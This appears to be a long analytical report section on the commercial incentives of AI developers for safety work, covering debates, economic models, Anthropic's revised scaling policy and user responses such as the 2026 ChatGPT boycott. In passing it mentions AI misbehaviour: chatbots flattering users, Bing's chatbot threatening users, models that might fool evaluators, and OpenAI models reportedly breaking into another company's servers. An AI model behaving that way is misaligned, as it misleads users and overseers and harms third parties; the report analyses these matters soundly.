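Anthropic's best example of a lasting tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company says it could not have developed Constitutional AI, in which a model helps judge and correct answers according to written principles, without this earlier work. It says the same of its automated red teaming. Anthropic adds that a developer needs institutional knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly. A company that runs a safety team for a commercial product has presumably acquired some.

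The company expects some present faults, such as bias, dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), to be representative of later problems, but it warns against assuming that the same solutions will work. Human feedback may be less reliable for more capable systems, because they may produce work that people cannot judge, or may fool them.

Habits developed through present-day work might last longer than techniques. Bowman says that a developer should prepare to pause development or withdraw a model, because a pause without preparation could be fatal to its finances and morale. A company that has withdrawn a popular product over an ordinary harm has had some practice, so it knows who can make the decision and which customers depend on the product.

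Bowman also proposes the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about such dangers. Under this test, a good safety policy should reassure outsiders even if the person carrying it out thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. He compares this to an organisation that follows a cybersecurity standard without expecting an attack and still gains some protection. Similarly, an engineer who routinely reviews every incident could spot an early sign of something worse without believing in it beforehand.

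All this assumes that the staff stay and that managers listen to them, but a developer can apparently lose in a year or two expertise that took much longer to build. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after both its leaders left in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that nearly half the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left.

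### What the companies have changed

OpenAI has moved more of its safety work to an earlier stage of development. In a 2025 statement, it said that if a model was too risky to release widely, it might limit access to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to reach the same rigour for AI.

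OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out controls for research, internal use and public release. Researchers contain models in isolated computing environments, and the company tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely while its own staff use them. OpenAI still holds to the idea of learning from use, but it now appears to want much more evidence before public release.

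OpenAI also announced that month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Such outside assessment could make a developer's warnings more believable even if the developer had handled present-day harms badly.

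Anthropic's position on release has changed too. In 2023 it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but had chosen to use it for safety research and release it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. In the critic's view, it did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy.

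From the start, Anthropic justified staying near the frontier by arguing that some dangers appear only in the largest models, and that a company without such models cannot study them. But in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay does not discuss the incentives of the company, its funders or its staff, all of whom stand to gain from faster progress. A company that needs advanced models for safety research also needs customers to pay for them, and that need probably sometimes influences its judgement about when a release is safe.

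### Christiano's warning and Casper's reply

Some people who worry about long-term risks think that present-day work could harm efforts to reduce them. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer learning from human feedback, gives the best-known version of this argument in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022). He cares about alignment mainly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%.

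Christiano agrees that today's models are useful for testing alignment techniques, and is especially interested in training them to be honest. He worries that companies also use those techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive. Users who find such products annoying may conclude that alignment means making AI bland, and then oppose research that could prevent a catastrophe. He wants to keep alignment techniques separate from the policies developers use them to carry out. Alignment would let a developer decide whether its system discusses politics or writes sexual content, but alignment researchers need not defend those decisions.

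A reader of Christiano's post gave the example of Stability AI, which had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual images. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, and the reader knew of at least one person who had bought expensive hardware to modify models as a result. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how an unpopular safeguard can push users towards systems that have none. Another reader expected no backlash as long as customers had a choice of products. Christiano disagreed, arguing that people get angry about many things that hardly affect them.

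Casper, who mainly researches methods for understanding the inside of AI models, accepted Christiano's warning in a reply but drew a different lesson. He thinks present-day harms are worth reducing for their own sake, and that the work also yields tools and laws that people can adapt later. Safe self-driving cars, for example, would require better ways to detect and handle unusual situations. Better recommender systems, which choose what people see online, would require progress in working out what people want rather than what they seem to want. Rules against discriminatory software would create definitions of harm, ways to seek compensation and a bureaucracy that could slow the release of riskier systems.

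Casper also argues that the greater danger to alignment's reputation comes from safety researchers who dismiss present-day problems and so alienate potential allies. He calls this "overwhelmingly clear", but his evidence is mostly conversations he had over a few months. One commenter pointed out that many AI engineers see campaigners against present-day harm as scolds, so safety researchers who join those campaigners could lose influence over the engineers.

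Christiano and Casper also discussed whether tools carry over between present-day faults and long-term risks. Christiano, who was studying how to detect anomalies in AI systems, said that many of his technical choices would look very strange to anyone who judged the research by its value for preventing car crashes. Casper replied that any misaligned model must misbehave on some inputs, so a method that finds those inputs should also find more ordinary faults. Another participant countered that a tool for checking whether a model truthfully reports what it knows would do little for a self-driving car, which fails because it cannot drive perfectly, not because it chooses to drive badly. Tools probably carry over better when researchers improve a general method than when they merely fit it to one product.

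### Where scarce researchers should work

Another objection, made by some of those who fear a catastrophe, is that the few people who can do good safety research should work directly on the largest risks. They accept that present-day harms matter, but also consider how much an extra researcher would achieve and whether anyone else would do the work. These criteria favour problems that companies have little incentive to fix, which is close to Guest and colleagues' advice to governments and charities.

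Suppose a researcher working directly on long-term risks makes 10 units of progress a year, and would make 3 units of progress on those risks by working on present-day harms instead, a carry-over of 30%. Moving that researcher to present-day work loses 7 units a year, so the move is worthwhile only if the reduction in present-day harm makes up for the loss. But if commercial pressure leads a company to hire three people for present-day work whom it would not otherwise have hired, it gains 9 units and loses none. The objection is therefore much stronger against a charity with a fixed budget than against a company whose customers pay for the extra staff.

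Companies have fixed budgets for some things, especially computing power. Sources familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave its safety staff the 20% of computing power it had promised. Their account suggests that long-term research can be denied resources inside a company, but it does not show that the computing power was used for work on present-day harms instead.

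Present-day work might also make long-term risks arrive sooner. Safer models are often better products, and they attract customers and investors whose money funds more powerful models. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. OpenAI has said that safety and capabilities should improve together. If capabilities improve faster than developers learn about safety, the same work could leave the public less prepared.

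### The charge of distraction

Conversely, people who care mainly about present-day harm often complain that attention to long-term risks distracts from it. In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and AI executives, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, who signed the statement and helped draft it, write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the most common concern they heard was that the statement distracted from harm that AI already does.

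The complaint is partly about attention, since a legislator who spends time on human extinction has less time for a benefits system that wrongly accuses people of fraud. It is also about motives, because a company may find it cheaper to discuss distant dangers than to accept rules for the product it sells today. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) takes long-term risks seriously, but it also criticises executives who talk only about those risks while fighting meaningful regulation now.

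A critic writing in Reboot, an online publication, extends the charge to the research itself, arguing that despite the talk of extinction, "alignment" in practice means building a product that people will pay for. The critic also considers the research poorly equipped to deal with widespread, concrete suffering. Christiano fears that the public will confuse alignment with corporate product policy, but this critic sees little difference between the two.

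Brauner and Chan reply that present and future harms share root causes. One is that developers do not know how to make systems reliably do what they intend. They cite a system meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Brauner and Chan say Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. They recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety research outside industry, because companies may cut their own safety funding when the market changes.

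Problems with the same cause may need different solutions. The owners of the health system could choose a better measure of need once somebody found the fault, but that would not help anyone detect hidden goals in a future model. The argument is more convincing about competition. A company that skips tests to beat a rival may release a rude chatbot this year and, for the same reason, something far more dangerous later. Brauner and Chan also deny that the statement was an industry ploy. They point out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. This is a fair answer about motives, but a sincere warning can still draw attention away from other problems.

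Tokson and colleagues argue that the same oversight can address both present-day harms and long-term risks. If a law requires red teaming because models produce toxic answers, the testers can also learn how easily people can manipulate a model and what dangerous information it contains. Liability for accidents with self-driving cars encourages careful testing of other systems. Once such laws exist, legislators can amend them as new threats appear, and fear of catastrophe may increase support for rules that also address discrimination and privacy. The argument applies less well inside a company, where a red team may use the same skills for both kinds of risk but still has to decide how to divide its time between them.

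### The facts in dispute

Many of the people in these debates want to reduce both kinds of harm. They disagree largely because they expect different answers to several factual questions:

- Does a good record on ordinary harm make people readier to believe a developer about dangers they have never seen? Casper's case for allies would gain from a yes, but the answer may differ between the public, officials and engineers.
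- Do serious failures appear first in a mild form? OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on early signs, while Anthropic thinks some dangers may give none until systems are very advanced.
- Do methods that researchers develop on today's models still work on a model that can deceive them? Casper expects more carry-over than Christiano does.
- Does present-day work bring additional people and money into safety, or take them from long-term research?
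- Does public concern about extinction reduce support for action on present-day harm? Tokson and colleagues expect it to raise support, and the critics of the 2023 statement expect the opposite.

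## The view that the incentives leave out harms to others

Critics who hold this view argue that a developer could have patient managers, a healthy margin and customers who punish every lapse they hear about, and still do too little about present-day harm. Some harm never becomes a cost to the developer, they say, and competition and customers' own tastes can make other harm profitable. Their case doesn't depend on anyone being careless or insincere. People with more faith in the market have replied to each argument, in some cases well.

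### Costs that fall on outsiders

The fault in the earlier example would cost the developer $2 million and its victims $50 million. If repairing it costs between $2 million and $52 million, the repair would leave people better off overall but the developer worse off. Neither better information nor a longer planning horizon would close this gap, because the $50 million loss falls on other people.

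In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) illustrate the problem with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Faulty brakes endanger the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase.

Drivers want good brakes for their own sake, though, and pedestrians benefit without paying. Markets can protect outsiders quite well when the same safeguard protects both customers and outsiders, as when a chatbot invents fewer facts. They do much worse with deepfakes, where a safeguard would protect only the person in the picture. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a buyer could use to suppress political speech. If no law makes the supplier liable for such misuse, safeguards may cost the supplier more than they save. Microsoft called for regulation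 of facial recognition for this reason.

Economists have a more general answer, that companies do not collect all the benefits of their products either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares when a monopolist would release an AI system of uncertain safety with when release would be best for society. The two times coincide if the company's share of the possible loss equals its share of the possible gain. For example, a safe system might earn its developer 10 and give users another 30, while an unsafe one might cost the developer 5 and other people 15. The developer then receives a quarter of the possible gain and bears a quarter of the possible loss, so it weighs the risk as society would. If other people stood to lose 150 instead, the developer would bear only about 3% of the loss while still receiving a quarter of the gain, and it would tend to release too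 early.

This reply is more convincing about when to release a system than about how much to spend on safeguards. Even in the balanced example, an unsafe system costs society 20 but the developer only 5, so the developer has too little reason to pay for a safeguard that would prevent the loss without reducing the benefits. The users' gains also do not compensate the victims.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also point out that the people who run and work at AI companies care about more than profit. They treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warn that if people keep assuming companies care only about profit, this can become true.

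### A reputation that rivals share

People who read that a chatbot has hurt someone may trust all chatbots less, including those of companies that had nothing to do with it. If an accident would cost an industry of five equal companies $100 million in profit, and the loss fell evenly, the company at fault would lose $20 million. It would not spend $30 million to prevent the accident, although prevention would leave the five companies $70 million better off in total.

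The economist Jean Tirole published a theory of such collective reputations in 1996. Outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they judge the member partly by the group. A group can then get stuck with a bad reputation, because members who behave well receive little credit for it and newcomers suffer for what their predecessors did.

But the best-known AI companies sell under their own names, and lawsuits are filed against specific companies, so part of the loss can fall on the company at fault alone. If that part is even an eighth of the $100 million and all five companies share the rest equally, the company at fault loses $30 million, which equals the cost of prevention.

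A shared loss also gives companies a reason to cooperate. If the five split the cost of prevention, each would pay $6 million to save $20 million. Askell and colleagues count large shared losses among five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety. The others are trust, large shared gains, little to lose by cooperating if rivals do not, and little to gain from exploiting rivals' cooperation.

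Reputation may also weigh less on newcomers than on established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and an entrant that each decide how much of their training data to label for performance and how much for safety. The two goals partly conflict, so labelling more data for safety lowers performance. A company suffers reputational damage if its safety violations exceed a limit, and the limit is looser for the entrant because the public and regulators watch it less closely.

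The entrant can then match the incumbent's performance with much less data. Even if the incumbent had unlimited data, the entrant would need only a finite amount. With settings based on language models, the amount the entrant needs at first grows in proportion to the incumbent's data, then as the 0.75 power of it, and finally stops growing. In the middle range, if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the entrant needs only 8 times as much.

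Jagadeesan and colleagues present this as a reason to worry less about monopoly. The result is worse for potential victims, because a careful incumbent can lose customers to a company that has less to fear from a scandal. The entrant's advantage should shrink as it grows and attracts more attention, but while the advantage lasts, the incumbent has a reason to press for the loosest safety standard its reputation can survive. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that entrants face a looser limit, but a small company that depends on a few nervous business customers might face a stricter one.

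### Competing on speed

Askell and colleagues argue that a delay for safety tests costs a developer most when being first is valuable. The first company to offer a new kind of system may win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch. It may also secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

Suppose two developers divide a market worth 100. Each can test its model thoroughly at a cost of 5, or skip the tests and expect to lose 10 through accidents. Two careful developers earn 45 each, and two hasty ones earn 40 each. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes 70 of the market, so it earns 60 and its careful rival earns 25. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by skipping the tests, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 45. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which the companies may all prefer a safer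 outcome that none of them can reach alone.

Brundage, one of the three, later described what looks like a mild form of it in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*. He observes that companies routinely disclose faults they have not fixed, such as false statements about health. He thinks this implies that competition leaves them no time to fix everything.

The race in the example depends on how much a company gains by arriving first. If arriving first won only 52 of the 100, a developer that skipped the tests would earn 42 against a careful rival. It could earn 45 by testing, so neither would want to rush. Latecomers can also copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulators to settle the rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They say their own analysis covers more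 pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Choi and colleagues show that competition can even make developers too slow. In their model, two developers can each release a system now or test it privately and release it later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and because developers build their systems in similar ways, each can learn about its own product from the other's accident. Each may therefore wait for its rival to take the risk. When the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low, the developers tend to release too early. When it is higher, they tend to hold back in the hope of learning from each other. When it is higher still, neither releases early, with or without competition.

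However, similar systems also make a race more likely. A developer gains most from being first if its rival's system also turns out to be safe, because otherwise it would have no competitor to beat. In some cases, each company releases early only because it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantages of being first, but they concede that governments have few ways to do this and may need to regulate releases directly.

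### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 and sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover ordinary harm to users, so it is relevant to present-day harm only by analogy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that Anthropic originally pledged to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge.

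Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three more specific reasons: its tests often could not settle whether a model had become dangerous, which weakened the public case for industry-wide action; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

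Competition was probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He thought the old policy would soon require protection against state-backed thieves, which Anthropic could not achieve in time without something close to a pause, potentially for years. He does not regard the AI race as a coordination problem. In his view, a company that stopped alone, before it could prove the danger, would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. But he accepts that slowing down might make sense if other developers could be relied on to do the same, so rivals still matter to his argument.

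Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. These conditions limit what Anthropic can lose by being careful alone, which should make cooperation easier. But if every company waits for strong evidence about the others, it might be that none goes first. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it considers reasonable. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

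Supporters of a race to the top can point to what the old policy achieved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. To comply with its own rules, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes it would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. Anthropic says the cost of these safeguards was reasonable. It could have lost its place in the market if it had paused for long. A developer can apparently keep an affordable commitment while its rivals press ahead, but it is much less likely to keep a promise to halt its main business.

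### Harm from what makes a product sell

Customers sometimes like the feature that causes the harm. Delaney and colleagues note that chatbots often claim to share the opinions a user has expressed. Chatbots can also be more likely to repeat a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, to a user who seems less educated. If the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree. A user who enjoys the agreement has no reason to complain and may come back more often.

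This changes the calculation for a one-year lapse. Improving the product lowers the threshold at which a mitigation pays for itself, but making a chatbot less flattering may raise it. If the work costs $10 million and drives away customers worth another $20 million in profit, the developer gives up $30 million. For the mitigation to pay for itself, the chance of discovery multiplied by the share of business lost must then reach 7.5% instead of 2.5% at a 10% discount rate, and 37.5% instead of 12.5% at a 50% rate.

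The same applies to other features that keep people talking. A chatbot that remembers a lonely user's troubles and is always available may comfort him but also keep him from calling a friend. The developer can easily count the extra messages, but it has no comparable measure of the effect on his friendships. The person harmed most may also be someone outside the conversation, as the lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's killing alleges.

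Flattery may not be profitable for long, however. People who discover that a chatbot agrees with everybody have less reason to ask for its opinion, and a company that uses one to check contracts wants it to point out mistakes. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained.

A developer's incentives depend heavily on how it earns its money. The think tank CNAS (2026) observes that companies' commercial strategies may lead users to demand either more or less safety. A chatbot that carries advertising earns more from longer conversations. A developer that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it may be content with shorter conversations. But subscribers who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel, so a subscription weakens the motive to encourage attachment without removing it.

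### Tsoy's model of providers and deployers

Competition can thus push safety spending up or down, and a formal model helps to show when it does which. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to its model to several competing deployers. They might be travel agencies that each want a chatbot for customer service. Events happen in this order:

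1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. It bargains with each agency over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with data of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone foresees the later steps. An accident, such as wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty. Each unit that an agency sells therefore costs it

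c = a + b/k^β

Here k is the cumulative safety investment in the agency's chatbot. Tsoy measures it in data, counting the agency's own data and the useful part of the provider's. The accident penalty b is what accidents add to the unit cost at the baseline level of safety, k = 1. The cost a would remain even with a perfectly trained model, and β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate. If β = 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost.

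Let λ be the price of one unit of the agency's data, and A the profit that the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one. The agency wants to keep the sum of its accident losses and its data costs, A × b/k^β + λ × k, as low as possible. It stops adding data when the next unit would save only as much as it costs, which happens when βbA/k^(1+β) = λ. Solving for k gives

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider has already supplied part of this amount, the agency adds only the remainder.

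With β = 1, k is the square root of bA/λ, so doubling the accident penalty b raises k by 41%. If bA/λ was 100, k rises from 10 to about 14. The accidents that training can prevent become 29% rarer, because their frequency is proportional to 1/k. Halving their frequency would require a penalty four times as large.

The penalty b includes only costs that fall on the agency. If the agency bears only a tenth of the harm, b is a tenth of what it would be if the agency bore all of it, and outsiders bear the rest. With β = 1, the agency then invests only about 32% as much as it would if it bore all the harm.

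Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Much of its gain comes at their expense, so the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with β = 1, five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical invest 53% too much by that measure.

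But when Tsoy adds consumers' gains from the market to the industry's profit, the best level of investment is higher, and the same five agencies fall about 3% short of it. This comparison still leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

The provider's data improve every agency's chatbot, so it can often reduce accidents more cheaply than the agencies can. But it must pay for the data before it negotiates the fees, and each agency then keeps part of the benefit. Suppose the provider obtains half of the benefit through subscription fees, and the usefulness of its data to the agencies grows only with the square root of the amount. It then invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they do not reach such a deal when each negotiates separately.

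As long as the agencies also do some safety training, they make up for the provider's low investment. Accidents don't increase, but the same level of safety costs more. If the agencies rely entirely on the provider, accidents can increase.

Some of Tsoy's extensions weaken the case for intervening in the market. Adding more providers lowers the fees but should leave investment in safety roughly unchanged. Counting harm to consumers does not always justify more investment, because safer systems are cheaper for companies to use, and wider use causes more of the accidents that no amount of training can prevent. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would achieve nothing, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

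In the main version of the model, the provider suffers no direct reputational loss when an agency's chatbot makes an error. This may be roughly right for a little-known supplier, but not for ChatGPT, where OpenAI is both provider and deployer. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. In Tsoy's model, extra safety data never makes a product less useful, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that safety and performance conflict. Their assumption seems more accurate for flattery, while Tsoy's seems more accurate for wrong advice about a booking. Both works are theoretical, and neither measures what companies spend on safety.

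### Research with little commercial pull

Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of AI safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected little increase in companies' incentives to study the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or to work in two other neglected fields. One is safety by design, the attempt to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave. It accounted for two of the 80 papers. In the other, which accounted for one paper, researchers create simple demonstrations of deception and other bad behaviour in AI models, on which they can test remedies.

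Research into whether AI systems seek power, which accounts for three papers, faces a more direct commercial obstacle. Most of the danger lies in the future, so the work does little for a company's reputation today. Some of the remedies would also make systems less able to pursue goals on their own, and that ability may be much of what customers want to pay for.

Companies have better reasons to develop safety tests, because a good result reassures customers and regulators. But a company that writes its own test has an incentive to make it easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that paying outsiders to write the tests may not solve this, since companies may prefer to hire people who write easier tests.

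These fields mostly concern large-scale risks, so the gaps are better evidence about long-term preparation than about harm to today's users. Companies also fund some research that brings them little immediate reward. Research on how AI models work internally made up 24% of the papers, although most customers will hardly notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that such research may help a company recruit researchers and eventually build better products. They also note that much of this research came from Anthropic and may reflect that company's values and history, in which case there is less reason to expect the same from its competitors.

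## How users, buyers, investors and staff have responded to harm

The business case for mitigation rests on the assumption that a developer loses business when people learn that its product has hurt someone. The loss from a scandal depends heavily on whether the people it angers are also the developer's paying customers.

### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI took Anthropic's place in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, and some ChatGPT users began a boycott (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

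*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, removals ran at about three times their average for the previous 30 days. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% in a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that OpenAI's deal with the department had damaged its reputation with consumers. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, and its revenue from subscriptions sold in the app rose by 60%. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

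The shift was smaller than the percentages make it look. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's, so the 10% rise in Claude's worldwide daily users on 2 March was equal to about one in 600 of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose by 3% that day. Its US daily users had fallen by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but many people probably use it less at weekends, and Lee puts the fall from the previous Monday at 2%. She reports that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17%, but this compares a Sunday with a Monday.

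Some of Claude's rise also came before the boycott. It was 124th among US iPhone apps on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew by 9% while Claude's doubled.

Lee's figures stop on 3 March, so they do not show whether people came back. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, is a rough guide. It was just over $25 billion at the end of February, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. By the end of September it was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). If OpenAI permanently lost customers to the boycott, new sales more than made up for the loss.

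The boycott was a political protest against OpenAI's choice of customer, not a response to harm from a fault in ChatGPT. But it showed that users who are angry enough can switch to a rival within hours, which makes the threat of losing them after a harmful incident more credible.

Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real women, and some of children, to undress or sexualise them. xAI first limited the image feature on the social network X to paying subscribers, which for a few days made the feature a reason to subscribe. It then blocked edits of this kind after governments objected. Even perfect figures on Grok's use would have been a poor guide to this harm, because the people who typed the requests got what they wanted and had little reason to leave, while most of the people in the photographs were not using the feature.

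### What business buyers say and do

The Pentagon is also a buyer, and it took its business elsewhere because Anthropic insisted on limits. The direct loss to Anthropic was small. Even the full $200 million is about 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue it reported for the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But a government can do more than cancel an order. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Anthropic had held its position in the face of "potentially crippling policy responses". A developer that limits what customers may do can therefore gain users and lose a powerful client in the same week.

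After OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July, Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) urged companies to revisit their contracts with AI suppliers. It suggested terms on testing, containment, emergency shutdown, human approval for sensitive actions, and who pays if the supplier's system escapes. It did not show that any buyer had rejected a supplier for refusing such terms.

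Sales figures suggest that buyers cared mostly about things other than harm. OpenAI said in August that more than two million businesses used its products, twice as many as a year earlier. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* attributes OpenAI's growth partly to demand for coding software and notes that the company had cut prices on some models. The same article credits Anthropic's success with businesses to tools that simplify complex work. Anthropic's reputation for safety may also have helped, but revenue figures don't show how many customers chose Claude for that reason.

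A researcher would have to hold the product constant to separate the two motives. Suppose a supplier sold the same model for $100 per user, or for $110 with an independent safety audit. If 60% of buyers said in a survey that they would pay for the audit but only 15% did, the supplier should plan its spending around the 15%. Even that figure would mostly reflect buyers' concern for themselves. For example, a bank might pay to protect its customers' data and still not care whether the same supplier's chatbot flatters lonely teenagers.

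### Staff who leave and staff who stay

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. According to WGCU, they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Their departure may have cost OpenAI more than any other staff departure has cost an AI developer. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI might have earned some of Anthropic's revenue if the group had stayed.

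Nobody could have predicted a loss of that size in 2021, so the prospect can hardly have influenced OpenAI's decisions then. The founders also left before ChatGPT existed, so they were not reacting to harm it had done to users. But a developer might now take such complaints seriously, because the case shows that a few senior researchers who leave together can become a competitor.

Resignations also remove critics from a company, as happened when members of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in 2024, and the remaining staff may be less inclined to object next time.

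Staff do not always push towards caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and press reports linked the decision to disagreements about safety. Almost all staff threatened to leave unless the board took him back, and he returned within days. Employees may have trusted Altman more than the board, or worried about what their shares would be worth without him. Either way, the threat of losing staff worked against the directors who had tried to restrain the company's leadership.

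Owning shares can give employees a financial reason to help prevent large, likely scandals, but also to keep quiet about small or improbable ones. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) forecasts that the company's stock market listing will create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. If one of them held $5 million in shares and thought that delaying a release for safety tests would lower the share price by 10%, arguing for the delay could cost her $500,000. But if a scandal would halve the share price, and the tests made it more than 20 percentage points less likely, she would come out ahead on average.

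### How an event study works

Share prices should be the easiest place to look for a reputational penalty, because investors try to estimate future profit and their estimates change by the minute. Researchers do this with an event study. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain the usual method. A researcher first looks at a period of ordinary trading and estimates how strongly a company's shares move with the whole market and with its own industry. The researcher then applies these estimates to the day of the event:

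abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company's shares normally move by half as much as the market, plus the full movement of its industry. On the day of a scandal, the market falls by 1% and the industry by 2%, so the expected return is −2.5%. If the shares fall by 6%, the abnormal return is −3.5%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $3.5 billion. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because the news may leak early or investors may take time to react.

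The method can give the wrong result when a scandal also affects rivals. If the news makes investors nervous about every AI company, the scandal causes part of the industry's fall, but the calculation treats that fall as part of the expected return and so understates the damage. If investors expect customers to move to the rivals, the rivals' shares rise and the calculation overstates the damage. This matters especially in AI, where companies may share a reputation and also compete for the same customers.

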